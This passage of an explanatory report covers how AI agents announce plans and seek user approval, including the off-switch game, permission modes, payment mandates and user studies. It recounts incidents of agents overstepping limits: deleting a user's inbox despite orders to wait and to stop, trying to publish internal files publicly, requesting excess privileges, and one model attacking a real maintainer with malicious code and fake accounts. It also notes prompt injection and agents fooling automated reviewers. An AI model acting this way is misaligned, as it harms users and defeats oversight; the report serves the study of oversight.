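| **Added delay** | Holds messages back for one or more steps | The gain depends on instant delivery |

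The first three would settle most of the doubts about the grid experiment.

Keeping messages the same size across methods matters less if a method still works with smaller ones. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which a language model designs the agents' messages, shrank the messages and left the rest of the method unchanged. Performance largely held up, but compressing the messages too much slowed learning in the harder of two scenarios.

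Vyaltsev and colleagues shuffled the messages among trained agents in mazes, and success dropped sharply, especially in large teams. It dropped about as much when they removed the intended actions from the messages, or when each agent kept sending its first, random intention instead of its updated one. Removing the rest of the message had little effect on success. These agents therefore relied on up-to-date announcements. Agents trained without them might have found another way to coordinate, so the researchers also compared their method with one that used the same kind of network, the same training data and about the same number of parameters, but no revised intentions. Agents that revised their intentions generally succeeded more often, though the advantage was modest in some settings.

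Shuffling can also put a number on the value of content. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested language models that pass their internal states to another model, which then answers a question. They split the total effect on accuracy into two parts:

real − none = (other − none) + (real − other)

Here "real" is the accuracy with the actual message, "none" the accuracy without one, and "other" the accuracy with a message about a different problem. On competition maths problems, messages raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by 15.0 percentage points. Messages about a different problem raised it by 8.3 points, so the content accounted for the remaining 6.7. On easier arithmetic problems, receiving any message lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, but the content offset most of this loss with a gain of 5.2, leaving a total effect of −1.0. The samples were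 small (60 and 100 problems) and the messages were not plans, but the same subtraction works for announcements.

Zhang and Emu also let the receiving model write a message to itself with the same amount of computation. On the arithmetic problems, this worked at least as well as the other model's message, so there was no sign that a second agent was needed. Tests of announcements, such as those in Kim and colleagues' work on Intention Sharing, use private forecasts as the same kind of control. In *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025), robots that shared their forecasts did best. Robots that kept their forecasts private still clearly outperformed robots that exchanged single-step messages and had no world model, so a good part of the benefit came from forecasting itself.

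*Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents to use language and found that they performed better at their task even when they could not communicate. A team with messages may therefore beat a team without them partly because the extra training taught its agents to represent their surroundings better.

A test of a random speaking order also needs a comparison with agents that announce nothing, because SeqComm's agents often did worse with a random order than without announcements.

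Tests with unfamiliar partners also need a comparison with agents that don't communicate. Agents that trained together lose their shared habits when they change partners, whether or not they communicate, so the reviewer should look at how much more coordination the communicating agents lose. A receiver can also react to a stranger's message and still misunderstand it. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand" and proposes a stricter version.

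Song and colleagues use both fixed and varying message delays. Agents can learn to allow for a fixed delay because every message is equally old. With a varying delay, two plans that arrive together may have been sent at different times, and one sender may already have changed its plan in response to the other.

### Reading follow-through beside the team's score

Follow-through is the share of announcements that match the action the sender then takes. It is easy to calculate when messages have a plain meaning, but it can be high in a team that coordinates badly and low in one that coordinates well. With the crossing's scores, five pairs of robots might behave like this:

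| What the robots do | Follow-through | Team score |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce "go", and both go | 100% | −1 |
| Both announce "wait", and both wait | 100% | 0 |
| One announces "go" and goes, the other announces "wait" and waits | 100% | 1 |
| Both announce "go", then one gives way | 50% | 1 |
| One announces "wait" and goes, the other announces "go" and waits | 0% | 1 |

The robots in the first pair always do what they announce, and they crash. In the fourth pair, one robot departs from its announcement in response to the other's announcement, which is the purpose of announcing. The fifth pair coordinates perfectly by doing the opposite of what it announces. Broken announcements can be just as harmless among language models, as when the Llama agents promised to order expensive meals and ordered cheap ones.

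Follow-through also needs to be compared with the rate expected by chance. If a robot announces "go" 90% of the time and goes 90% of the time, but the two are unrelated, it still keeps 82% of its announcements (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Speaker consistency corrects for this and would be zero. It would also be zero for a robot that always announces "go" and always goes, even though it is perfectly reliable. Follow-through is therefore the better measure of whether a partner can rely on an announcement, and speaker consistency of whether the partner learns anything from it.

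Learned messages, such as Hill and colleagues' eight symbols, have no plain meaning to compare with an action. The reviewer can instead compare the simulated steps behind each message with the steps the agent then takes. This shows whether the sender kept to its plan, but not whether its partner could have worked out that plan from the symbols.

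## When an assistant should announce an action to its user

An announcement lets a teammate adjust its own action, as robot 2 does at the crossing when it hears "I am going". A user usually has no action of their own to change. When they read "I am going to email all 38 customers", they decide whether to let the assistant go ahead, have it do something different or stop it.

The user has authority over the assistant but takes in messages more slowly than a trained teammate. Kim and colleagues' agents learned to interpret each other's numbers over many training episodes. A user has had no such training, so the assistant has to use plain words. It also has to be brief, because nobody would read as many messages before each email the assistant sends as SeqComm's agents exchange before each move.

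A drone using Robust MADER can take silence during its waiting time as a sign that its new path is clear, but an assistant should keep waiting if its user hasn't replied, because the user may not have read the message. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an even stricter "Watch Mode", in which an agent logged into something sensitive, such as an email or bank account, pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation.

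### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give a formal case for asking first. A robot wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action a and has three choices:

- a: act at once, bypassing the human.
- w(a): tell her that it would like to do a, then wait. She either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
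- s: switch itself off, which scores 0.

The action is worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot knows only how likely each value is. If π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, the advantage of asking over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. In that case

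Δ = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] )

The robot's expected gain from letting the human decide is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The robot has no reason to disable its off switch, because she would press it only to stop an action that would be bad for her.

Suppose an assistant wants to delete a folder to make room for a job its user is waiting for. With probability 0.8 nobody needs the folder, and deleting it is worth 10 points. With probability 0.2 it holds the only copy of something the user needs, and deleting it loses 30 points. Deleting it without asking is worth 8 − 6 = 2 points on average. A user who judges perfectly allows the deletion only when nobody needs the folder, so asking is worth 8 points on average, and Δ is 8 − 2 = 6.

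The game doesn't charge for interrupting the user. If a question costs c points, and the user approves bad deletions with probability m, asking is worth

8 − 6m − c

This is more than 2 only if c is below 6(1 − m). If the user lets through half the bad deletions, asking is still worthwhile as long as c is below 3 points. If the user lets through 90% of them, c has to be below 0.6. An m of 0.9 is realistic, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which paid testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw.

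Users can also reject good actions. If they do so with probability f, asking is worth 8(1 − f) − 6m − c. Even with c = 0, asking is worse than acting at once when m = 0.9 and the user rejects more than 7.5% of good deletions. If the user approves four prompts in five at random, asking is worth only 1.6 points, again with c = 0. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, when the user's response is unrelated to the action's value, asking can never beat the better of acting and stopping. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

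For adults who sometimes err, they use the rule

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, the user approves 73% of good deletions but only 5% of bad ones, and asking is worth about 5.6 before its cost. The rule makes mistakes rarer as the stakes rise. Someone who has stopped reading the prompts approves large mistakes as readily as small ones, so the rule makes approval prompts look safer than they are with an inattentive user.

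If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′ measures how quickly the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrides what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term is what the robot gains from her judgement, and the second is what it would lose if her overrides were random. If a user approves everything the robot was already going to do, both terms are zero, so asking has only drawbacks.

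A designer could make the robot ask more often by making it less sure of itself. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to ask but lowered the value of its work, and that value fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

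The game shows that an agent with the right goal and the right uncertainty would choose to ask. Current assistants ask because their developers trained them to or because the software stops them until the user answers. Their designers therefore have to decide in advance when the assistant should ask, whereas the robot in the game works this out for itself.

### Approving a plan or each step

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a plan mode in Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. In this mode, Claude reads files, runs commands to explore the program and writes a plan, and the software normally blocks changes to the code until the user approves the plan. The user can let Claude carry on under an automated safety check, review each edit, or send the plan back with comments. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor.

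The human in the off-switch game can only allow an action or stop it, so the game leaves out the benefit of correcting one. Suppose a user who rejects a bad deletion can name another folder whose deletion is worth 7 points. If the user's judgement is perfect, asking is then worth 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4 points instead of 8.

A plan preview also takes less of the user's time than a prompt at every step. If a task has 20 steps and each prompt loses 0.5 points, prompting at every step loses 10 points. If only one step is as risky as the deletion, this loss is larger than the 6 points even a perfect user could save. But the assistant writes the plan before doing the work, so it can't describe problems it only finds later. A prompt at the risky step can describe the actual folder.

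Anthropic's browsing assistant, Claude in Chrome, has used both designs. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the older side panel shows a plan listing the websites Claude will use and its approach. After the user approves the plan, Claude works alone within those limits. The newer panel has no plan. It uses an automated check by default, but in manual mode Claude may ask a question or two about the task and then requests approval before each action. Planning ahead may work less well for browsing than for programming, because an assistant can read a whole program before changing it but can't see most web pages until it visits them.

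### Which actions need approval

An assistant that asks about some steps and not others needs a rule for choosing them. If an action does harm L with probability q, and the user catches a harmful one with probability 1 − m, asking is worthwhile when

q × L × (1 − m) > c

provided the user rarely rejects good actions. This has the same shape as Tambe's rule for telling teammates about a change. For the deletion, q × L is 6. For an edit that loses 1 point if it is wrong, with the same q, it is 0.2, and an inattentive user reduces that to 0.02.

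The advice in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* fits this rule. It offers developers an instruction telling the model that it needs permission for steps such as publishing a site or writing to someone else's application, but not for reversible tasks, read-only actions or anything the user has already authorised.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes three situations in which Google's browser agent turns to its user before acting. The agent asks before visiting sites on a list of sensitive ones, such as those for banking or medical records. It also asks before signing in with a saved password. Before purchases, messages and other consequential steps, it tries to pause and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step. Software can apply the site list without fail, but the list doesn't cover sensitive sites left off it. The rule about consequential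 steps covers situations nobody listed, but it depends on recognising which steps are consequential.

Developers disagree about whether an assistant should ask before taking some actions or never take them. Chrome's agent and ChatGPT's agent ask before making a purchase, whereas the guide for Claude in Chrome lists purchases among the actions Claude may not take. A ban protects a user who would have clicked "yes" without reading, but it also prevents purchases the user wanted.

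A written rule can help a model that doesn't already ask when it should. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in workplace software with deliberately ambiguous instructions. Adding a policy on when to get the user's approval cut the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for GPT-6 Astra fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, because Astra had already learned to be careful with consequential actions.

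### What the user needs to see

In the off-switch game, the human knows what the action is worth to her, but a real user often knows only what the announcement contains. "Run cleanup.py?" gives the user nothing to judge, so even a careful user will approve bad actions. "Permanently delete 214 files from the archive folder, including three that changed this week, with no backup" shows the effect, the number of files and that the deletion is irreversible. For a message or a payment, the prompt should also name the recipient.

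OpenAI's guidance recommends having the model do all the authorised work before asking for approval, so that the user approves "a concrete, reviewable result". For example, an assistant would show the user a finished email and its recipients rather than ask whether to write one. If the user refuses, the assistant has wasted some work, but that is usually less of a burden than asking the user a second question. For work that takes hours, showing the user a plan early is still useful because it can reveal a misunderstanding before the assistant builds on it.

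A clear description may also be false. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that the assistant reads, which is called prompt injection. An assistant that follows them may announce one thing and do another, or mistakenly describe a harmful action as part of the task. The approval screen is therefore more reliable if it gets its facts from a source other than the assistant, for example by showing the recipients from the email program next to the assistant's summary.

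### Signed permission to buy

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by AI agents, applies this principle to payments. It treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. When the user is present, a purchase works as follows:

1. The merchant gives the agent a signed record of the checkout.
2. The agent prepares two permissions, called mandates. The checkout mandate authorises the purchase, and the payment mandate authorises the payment.
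3. A "trusted surface" shows the purchase to the user and obtains a signature. It has to run on ordinary deterministic code, with no language model involved.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that provides the user's payment details. That company checks it and returns a credential for the payment.
5. The merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches the checkout it issued, then takes the payment and returns a receipt.

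Each mandate contains a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from its contents that changes if any detail changes. If the user approves a printer for £120 and the price rises to £160, the old approval no longer matches, and the merchant will refuse it even if the agent missed the change or is trying to hide it. Unlike Christoffersen and colleagues' simulated contracts, this protocol has merchants and payment companies to do the checking.

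The user can also approve limits in advance and leave. The agent later chooses a purchase and signs it with its own key, and the merchant and the payment provider each check it against the limits relevant to them. AP2 recommends that this permission expire as soon as the task allows. The agent may not present a second permission until it receives a rejection of the first, so that one approval can't be used to pay for two orders.

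Neither form guarantees that the user gets what they wanted. "Running shoes, up to £100" lets the agent buy the wrong size, and a person may sign an exact checkout without reading it. The signature shows what the user authorised, and the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute.

### When the plan changes

Payments are unusually easy to check because an amount or a merchant either matches the approval or doesn't. Most plans also contain looser parts, and these products differ in what they hold fixed:

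| | What the user approves | What calls for a new approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code, plan mode** | A written plan, which the user can edit | Every edit, if the user chose to review them |
| **Claude in Chrome, older panel** | A list of websites and an approach | Another website, a departure from the plan, a download or sensitive information |
| **Chrome's own agent** | One sensitive step | The next sensitive step |
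| **AP2, user present** | One exact checkout | Any change to the checkout |
| **AP2, user absent** | Limits on a purchase | A purchase outside the limits |

An assistant can ask for approval less often if the user approves limits instead of exact details, because fewer changes will then break what it promised. Suppose a user approves "a printer for up to £150 from either of these two shops". The assistant need not ask again if the price rises from £120 to £140, but it should ask before using a third shop. It should also ask again before going beyond what the user approved by adding a recipient, spending more, sharing new information or making something harder to undo. The new request should begin with what has changed, because a user who sees the whole plan again may assume it is the same.

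Someone also has to notice the change. Software can check a web address against an approved list, but it can't easily tell whether Claude is still following "the approach", so that part of the promise depends on Claude noticing when it has departed from the approach. An assistant that wrongly believes it has kept to the plan, as some of the CooperBench agents did, would see no reason to ask.

An assistant should ask before the first step it can't reverse, even if the most dangerous step comes later. The robot in the off-switch game stops before it has done anything, but a user who stops an assistant halfway through moving a database may be left with two incomplete copies.

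### Protecting users without asking first

Each prompt can also change how carefully the user reads the next one. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues that frequent prompts make users of OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, less safe. Some users switch to a mode with no restrictions. Others write rules that are far too broad, such as one allowing every command that begins with "python", or approve commands they don't understand. In the deletion example, a harmless prompt that raised m by 0.01 would take 0.06 points off the value of the next important one. A hundred harmless prompts could use up all the benefit of asking about the deletion.

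One alternative is to limit what the assistant can do. Codex runs in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that by default lets it edit files in the current project but not use the network. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from their own company, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Chrome's designers restrict their agent to websites related to the task. These limits work even when nobody notices an attack, but they don't stop an assistant from deleting the wrong file among those it is allowed to edit.

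A second AI agent reviewed the remaining 720 actions, each of which would otherwise have interrupted the user. It approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Anthropic has made a similar automated check the default in Claude Code for most of its subscribers. In Anthropic's experiment, the check caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

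People and AI systems attacking OpenAI's reviewer misled it into approving some commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that an assistant hiding its intentions could write a request that looked harmless. A reviewer is also better at judging danger than at judging what the user wants. It can recognise a command that would expose a password, but it may have no way to know that the user wanted to keep the old logo. A plan preview can reveal that kind of disagreement, and users of Claude Code reject plans much more often than single commands.

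Making actions reversible is another alternative. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends letting Codex edit freely in folders under version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file, and starting it in read-only mode elsewhere. Suppose the assistant deletes the folder without asking but keeps a copy. If the user notices a bad deletion, with probability d, restoring the folder costs 1 point instead of 30. The assistant's action is then worth

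8 − 0.2 × (d + 30(1 − d)) = 2 + 5.8d

If the user notices half the bad deletions, this comes to 4.9 points. If the user notices only one in ten, it is about 2.6, the same as asking a user who approves nine in ten bad deletions, but without the user having to answer a question. Most of the advantage therefore depends on people being better at noticing harm afterwards than at foreseeing it from a prompt. That is likely when a web page disappears, but much less likely when one figure in a long spreadsheet is wrong.

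Reports after the action can help with the less visible mistakes if they describe effects as clearly as a good prompt would. Chrome's agent lists each step in a work log as it acts, and the user can take over or stop it at any time. Codex can record its actions and the approvals it received, though this is off by default. A log of every command may be as tiring to read as the prompts it replaced, so a short report of what changed and how to undo it would serve most users better.

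A backup can't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again. Narrow permissions can prevent such actions, but if the task requires one, the remaining protection is for an automated reviewer or the user to check it beforehand. Anthropic has made automated review the default, but still recommends that people check Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

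## How plan announcements work out between assistants and users

A plan preview protects a user only if the user notices any mistakes in the plan and the assistant then follows it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied both conditions with 248 people recruited online. Each person did six everyday tasks with the assistant, such as repaying a credit card or setting an alarm. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than today's models, and acted only in a simulation, so its mistakes cost nobody any money.

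For each task, the assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action. The researchers compared four groups of participants. One group let the assistant plan and act alone, one could edit the plan, one could correct or replace each action, and one could do both.

### Whether people catch a flawed plan

The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that it covered the whole request with all the necessary details. Three of the assistant's own plans were flawed and three were perfect. The table gives the average scores and the share of participants who ended up with the right result:

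| Task | Plan score | Score when users could edit | Success, assistant alone | Users edit plan | Users check actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two currency trades** | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| **Credit card repayment** | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| **TV repair booking** | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| **Weekday alarm** | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
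| **Return flights** | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| **Trip to Japan** | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| **Average** | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing made the perfect plans worse. Success on the alarm task fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not the actions. Across all the tasks, participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times, so some participants probably cut details that the assistant needed. One participant complained that the planning was "far, far too detailed".

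Editing the plan did help with the currency trades. The assistant's plan put both trades into one step, but the software turned each main step into a single action, so it made one trade and skipped the other. A tutorial had explained this rule, and the plan editor had a button for splitting a step. Even so, only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan got the right result, compared with none of those who couldn't.

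Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the flawed ones, the same as for the perfect ones. All the plans were well organised and covered most of the request, so the flawed ones looked much like the others. He and colleagues conclude that plausible plans can mislead people into trusting an assistant when it is wrong.

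But a plan's score did not reliably predict whether it would work. When the assistant worked alone, the flawed credit card plan gave the right result 78% of the time, so the 79% of that group who trusted it had some reason to. The perfect trip plan gave the right result only 6% of the time, and 81% trusted it. The study counts trust in the card plan as misplaced and trust in the trip plan as justified. The currency plan is better evidence of misplaced trust, since it never worked unedited and at least 80% of the people who saw the unedited version trusted it.

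Checking each action clearly helped only with the trip task, where success rose from 6% to 23%. The assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and users couldn't see this mistake until the assistant had chosen. Across the six tasks, neither checking actions nor editing plans gave a consistent gain. People who could edit the plans also found the work more demanding and felt less confident about the plans.

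These participants were doing tasks set by someone else, for a bonus of £0.05 per good plan or correct result. People planning their own trip would know more about what they wanted and have more reason to check the assistant's work.

### How people use approval prompts

According to Anthropic, people using its assistant Claude Code for their own work reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Some of the rejected plans probably contained no mistake, because users can also reject a plan when they have changed their minds or want to add something.

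People may still be reading permission prompts even though they approve 97% of single actions, because most commands are harmless. Even OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99% of the actions it checked. A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who notices, as Anthropic did in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

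The testers refused 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With this drop, asking before deleting the folder in the earlier example would be worthwhile only if the penalty for asking were at most about 0.3 points, down from about 1 point.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue. The drop within a session may overstate this fatigue, since people who click through prompts quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. But even when they had seen few prompts in a session, about five in six approved the dangerous command.

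Many users skip some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

Habits also differ with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic attributes this to people switching from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. People who dislike giving an agent that much freedom may also quit before reaching 750 sessions, which could account for some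 of the difference.

Interrupting an assistant can save the user many prompts, but only if the user is watching, recognises a mistake in time and can stop the assistant.

### Trials of joint planning

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, lets the user and the assistant write the plan together. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe how it works:

1. The user describes a task, and the assistant asks a question if the request is unclear.
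2. The assistant writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language.
3. The user edits the steps directly or asks for changes in a message. The work starts only when the user accepts the plan.
4. The assistant regularly checks its progress. If it decides that it needs a new plan, it must get the user's approval again.
5. Before an irreversible action, the assistant asks for separate approval. Developers mark each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible, and a language model decides whether to ask about the last kind.

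Uploading a file always needs approval, clicking a button might, and scrolling never does. Mozannar and colleagues expected joint planning to clear up misunderstandings before the assistant spent hours on the wrong task. They also thought people who had agreed to a plan could watch its execution less closely.

A later study, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the second idea. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once, and could edit the plans, take over the browser and inspect every step. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the participants and the assistant together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from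 annual aquarium passes.

In the recipe task, the assistant usually went wrong because it didn't scroll down to a section whose heading was already visible. A user approving the plan "find all the tuna appetisers" would have no way to foresee that. In the failed pizza order, the assistant's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. A user who relies on the assistant's report can miss an error even when looking for one.

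The researchers then tried to make errors easier to find. Another twelve people judged completed tasks using three kinds of summary. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of what the assistant had done, and the most with a summary organised around what the task required. The researchers used these results to design a new display, which listed the task's requirements and the assistant's assumptions.

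A final group of twelve found errors faster with the new display, by 0.65 standard deviations (Hedges' g). Accuracy improved by only 0.18, which the researchers don't consider meaningful. But when people missed an error, they were more confident that the assistant was right, by 0.85. Twelve participants could easily be too few to detect a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason not to judge a display by how confident its users feel.

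People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the assistant had followed a reasonable process. Participants in the study by He and colleagues seem to have trusted flawed plans for much the same reason. A well-organised list of steps can make both the plan and the result look right, even if one date is wrong or one section of a page went unread. Showing the assistant's assumptions at least gives the user something specific to check. For example, "I assumed that both children need a ticket" is easier to correct than "I will compare the ticket prices".

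### Plans that leave the important choice open

An assistant can also fail after the user has approved a good plan. He et al. looked at 717 cases in which the plan scored 5, and the assistant got the wrong result in 235. In 48.9% of these failures, it chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an amount. In 48.5%, it failed to produce a valid action at some step, and in the other 2.6%, it chose the wrong action.

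Most of these failures probably came from the trip to Japan. Judging by the success rates in the two groups that couldn't edit plans, the trip caused about 86% of the failures with perfect plans, and the alarm and the flights caused the rest. The total of 235 is therefore a poor estimate of how often assistants depart from their plans in general.

The trip failed so often because one step was to choose from suggested itineraries. The assistant wrote the plan before it had the suggestions, so it couldn't announce which one it would pick, and the user could approve only how it would choose. Asking the user again once the options were available helped, but more than three-quarters of the trips were still wrong. Some participants didn't notice that an itinerary conflicted with the request.

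He and colleagues suggest displaying the predicted action beside each step while the user edits the plan. This might have shown users that the currency plan would lead to only one trade. They did not test the idea. It would help less with the trip, where the assistant needed search results before it could predict the action.

Long plans also give an assistant more chances to make mistakes. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes the engineer Shyamal Anadkat's warning that an agent with 95% accuracy on each step becomes unreliable over 20 steps. If the mistakes are independent, the agent completes all 20 steps correctly only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% accuracy, it does so 82% of the time.

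### When the first approach fails

An announcement can be accurate when the assistant makes it and become inaccurate when something unexpected happens. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. If the user had approved a plan to "upload the report", publishing it there might even have seemed to fit the plan, although it would have exposed internal information.

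An automated check blocked the upload to the public site, and Claude asked the user what to do next. Magentic-UI's rule about new plans is also meant for such cases, but it works only if the assistant recognises that it needs a new plan. If the user had approved the destination as well as the task, software could have caught the change without relying on the assistant's judgement.

The check has also caught a mismatch that wasn't caused by a change in circumstances. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Comparing the request with the action was enough to reveal the problem, so the check didn't depend on Claude's reason for choosing that role.

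### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described how an agent called OpenClaw deleted her email after she had told it to ask first. She had used it on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. For her real inbox, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to", an instruction the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

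According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process. Compaction replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary so that the model can continue working. But this may not be the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and that she might have missed something.

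The loss of the original instruction also can't explain why the agent didn't follow new ones. Yue told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., and it kept deleting until she ran to the computer it was running on. Perhaps it didn't read new messages while carrying out a series of commands. Whatever the reason, a user who plans to interrupt an agent needs a stop button that doesn't depend on the model.

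Yue's weeks of successful testing gave little evidence about this failure, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the conversation. A tester would have to run an assistant long enough for compaction to happen to find out whether it keeps a promise to ask first.

Keeping important instructions somewhere that compaction can't remove them might help. Wei and colleagues' ledger of promises is a related idea, though they did not test it on an agent sorting a huge inbox. A stronger remedy is to withhold permission to delete anything until the user confirms, because the agent then can't delete email even if it loses the instruction not to. Claude Code's plan mode works similarly.

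### Answers that don't guide actions

A model can also have the relevant information and still act against what it says when asked. This happened in follow-up experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted.

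In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code. They edited the summary of the model's earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the planned attack.

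When asked, Mythos 5 usually said the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise once it had about four pieces of evidence. When it continued the task instead, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 pieces. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

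These models didn't break an announcement, because saying that an attack would be harmful is not a promise to avoid it. But a user who asked "would this hurt anyone?" and was told "yes" would reasonably expect the assistant to stop. The models may attack anyway because the question makes them consider harm, while the task doesn't. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

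When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often gave poor reasons for deciding that the person was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for Claude that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers who use Claude keep such files too. A user who saw only the model's explanation, or an automated monitor that relied on its reasoning, might therefore approve the attack as part of a harmless exercise.

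The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. With only the 16 pieces of evidence, it had attacked in every run, but with the instruction it attacked in three of 25. The direct instruction worked much better than facts from which the model could have inferred it, though with so few runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Putting Yue's instruction back into the summary might likewise have made the deletions much less likely without ruling them out.

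Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model without this gap. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. If so, its better record may not fully carry over to ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test. All the models also ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, so the results describe the models' choices rather than what users of the finished products would encounter.

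### Checking actions instead of announcements

An automated check on each action can catch some failures whatever their cause. Anthropic ran its check on the same dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had seen, and it blocked 89.0% of them, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so having them review everything it let through would have raised the total only to 89.6%. People might do better if the check left them only a few prompts to read, but the experiment didn't test this.

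The difference was smaller in real use. Anthropic examined sessions flagged by its safety systems and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. A language model graded the harm, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product.

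Willison agrees that the check is better than constant approval prompts but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The check seems to work better with more information. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with artificial examples, Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks it missed then fell from 12% to 7%.

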